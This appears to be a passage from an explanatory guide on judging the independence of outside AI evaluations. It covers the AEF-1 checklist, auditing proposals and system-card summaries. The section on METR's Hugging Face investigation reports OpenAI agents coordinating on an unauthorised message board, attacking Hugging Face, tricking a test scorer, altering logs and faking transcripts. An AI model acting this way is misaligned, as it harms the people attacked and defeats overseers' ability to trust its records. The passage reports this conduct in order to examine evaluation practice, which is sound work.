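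The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 comes from Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. That leaves out someone who quit last month or has a job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives two examples from METR:

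- A contributor to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this.
- One evaluator in the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the talks, so METR seems to have volunteered what the checklist did not ask.

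He also points out that the ban on control covers only the developer under test, so it would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that tests Anthropic. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If it still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The other gaps he lists include shares held by an evaluator's sister, donors' stakes in AI companies and the hope of future access.

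AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, so a conscientious evaluator would report many of these ties anyway. But a careless one could fill in the checklist truthfully and leave out something important. Each "No" is an answer only to the exact question asked. Disclosure does little to address evaluators' hope of future access, since nearly all who test unreleased models share it.

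### What "Frontier AI Auditing" would add

AEF-1 covers individual evaluations, while a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues proposes a system for auditing whole companies. They recommend AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and consider risks across the organisation. Readers can apply the same idea without an audit by asking how much of a report's conclusion would still hold if the developer had misled the evaluator.

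They would make auditors disclose their financial relationships, including shares in AI companies. They would also require a cooling-off period for people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. This would cover auditors who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer from it, both of which AEF-1's checklist misses. But if auditors had to wait 48 months after leaving a developer, many of the people who best understand frontier models could not audit them until their knowledge was out of date.

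Finally, they want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the US. It would be a nonprofit whose standards would need government approval, and it could hold bad auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation.

| | AEF-1 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One evaluation at a time | The whole company, including security and decision-making |
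| Status | A standard that evaluators already use | A set of proposals |
| Strength of the result | Minimum conditions, with disclosures | Four levels of assurance |
| Money | The developer may not control the evaluator; the evaluator discloses other ties | Compulsory disclosure, and research into other ways to pay auditors |
| Changing jobs | A question about current employment | Cooling-off periods in both directions |
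| Who checks the evaluator | The evaluator completes the checklist itself | A separate body that could revoke accreditation |

Some of the same people were involved in both documents. Three of the paper's 48 authors worked at METR and two at Apollo Research. Another, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that an author listed under an insurance-related company also sits on METR's board. Only the lead author, Miles Brundage, is responsible for every claim in the paper.

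Among the authors' employers, METR relies on donations, Apollo Research charges its clients, and others are universities. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's members belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have long worried about dangerous AI.

These organisations would gain work and influence if developers adopted their rules, so they have an interest in how demanding the rules are. But some of the proposals would work against their interests. For instance, a cooling-off period would make it harder for METR, which already struggles to hire, to recruit from OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI companies help fund research into the quality of audits, and that research would need the same protection from its funders as the audits.

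### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after they attacked Hugging Face is a good test of the six questions because METR published most of the terms. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt did the work. METR and Redwood both published the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so the two copies count as one source.

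METR writes that OpenAI "brought us into its live investigation process", which leaves open who first suggested METR's involvement. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. They had seven specific questions to answer about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes.

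By the end of three site visits totalling six days, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' unauthorised message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning.

OpenAI could have ended the investigators' work by not inviting them back. Their third visit corrected at least one misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent that organised much of the cheating.

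METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits on the investigation. Some of the work would have been impossible without such help, because three people could not read everything. They spent 18 person-days on site between them, so they would have had to read:

1,300 / 18 ≈ 72 transcripts per person per day

Each transcript was extremely long, so AI agents did much of the analysis, with mixed results. For example, the investigators' automated classifier was so bad at separating attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to alter the logs that the investigators merged the two categories in a chart. Readers cannot work out how much of the material a person could have read, because OpenAI had METR remove some of the numbers for commercial reasons.

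OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers have to trust that the paraphrases are accurate.

The evidence supports some of the conclusions much better than others:

- The message board's records are good evidence that roughly 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate, partly because the data missed a small share of the activity.
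- METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. This is less certain, because it depends on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced them.
- The agents successfully faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A fake good enough to fool the investigators would not be in that figure.
- Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with the main organiser. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

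METR's report cannot show why training produced this behaviour, whether OpenAI responded properly or whether its fixes will work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of the causes could take weeks or months. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims, so OpenAI cannot use METR's work as an endorsement. The investigators' personal opinions are also separate from the findings. One investigator called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but made clear this was a personal view.

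Apart from the credits, METR was financially independent of OpenAI, but it depended on OpenAI for the scope, the data and permission to publish details. The alarming findings are still credible, because METR published them despite having good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The reassuring statements, such as the claim that all the faking METR saw was small in scale, deserve more caution.

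### A summary in a system card

Readers usually have much less information for judging independence when an outside test is reported as a summary, like those in system cards. One example is METR's unpaid evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, whose summary Anthropic could edit before METR approved it.

This answers the questions about fees and editing, and Anthropic clearly controlled access, since nobody else could provide its model before release. But several things are impossible to tell from the finished summary:

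- It does not show what Anthropic changed. The company may have corrected a date or removed the word "serious", and both would leave a smooth final text.
- METR's approval shows that it could accept the wording, but not that it would have chosen it. It may have given up a sharper sentence to keep a more important one.
- If METR had refused to approve the text, Anthropic might have published the disagreement or left out the evaluation altogether. Readers see only the summaries on which both sides agreed.
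- Readers cannot tell which other evaluators Anthropic considered, or whether any of them turned it down because of the terms.

None of this suggests that Anthropic distorted the result. METR's earlier reviews of the company's risk reports included plenty of criticism, which makes it less likely that METR would sign something it thought was false. But readers who trust the result for that reason are relying more on METR's reputation than on the summary, and they could not do the same for an evaluator they had never heard of.

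The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to publish its own account. SecureBio does this where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Readers can then compare that account with the developer's system card. If SecureBio listed three concerns and the card mentioned only one, the developer would need to explain why it left out the other two.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

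Four omissions should make a reader suspicious, but each of them can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer wrote the summary | The evaluator is small and had no time to publish, or its full report contains dangerous details | Whether the evaluator has published even a short statement confirming the summary |
| Nothing about access | The developer cut details to keep the system card readable | The model version, the dates, and whether the safeguards were on |
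| No negative findings | The developer fixed the flaws before release, or the model lacks the ability that the test looked for | What the testers tried, and what result would have counted as bad |
| Nothing about limits | The limits are in a longer report | How long the test lasted, and which requests for access the developer refused |

Evaluators can safely disclose a lot about their tests even in biology, where missing details are easiest to excuse because a full account could help someone make a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports, including what the tests measure, how testers run them and how the results affect decisions. The need for secrecy doesn't justify a developer leaving out all of this information.

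A single omission from a system card means little. A pattern is more worrying, such as when a developer's outside evaluators never seem to find problems, across different evaluators and tests, but the same evaluators report problems at other companies. The developer may be unusually careful, or its contracts may prevent evaluators from publishing unfavorable findings.

Visible disagreement in a report is usually a good sign, because it shows that at least one of the teams involved was free to object. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on companies to bring in several organisations and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff.

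Readers should also check how old the evaluation is. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Few evaluations include an expiry date, so readers have to find out whether the developer has since changed the model or its safeguards.
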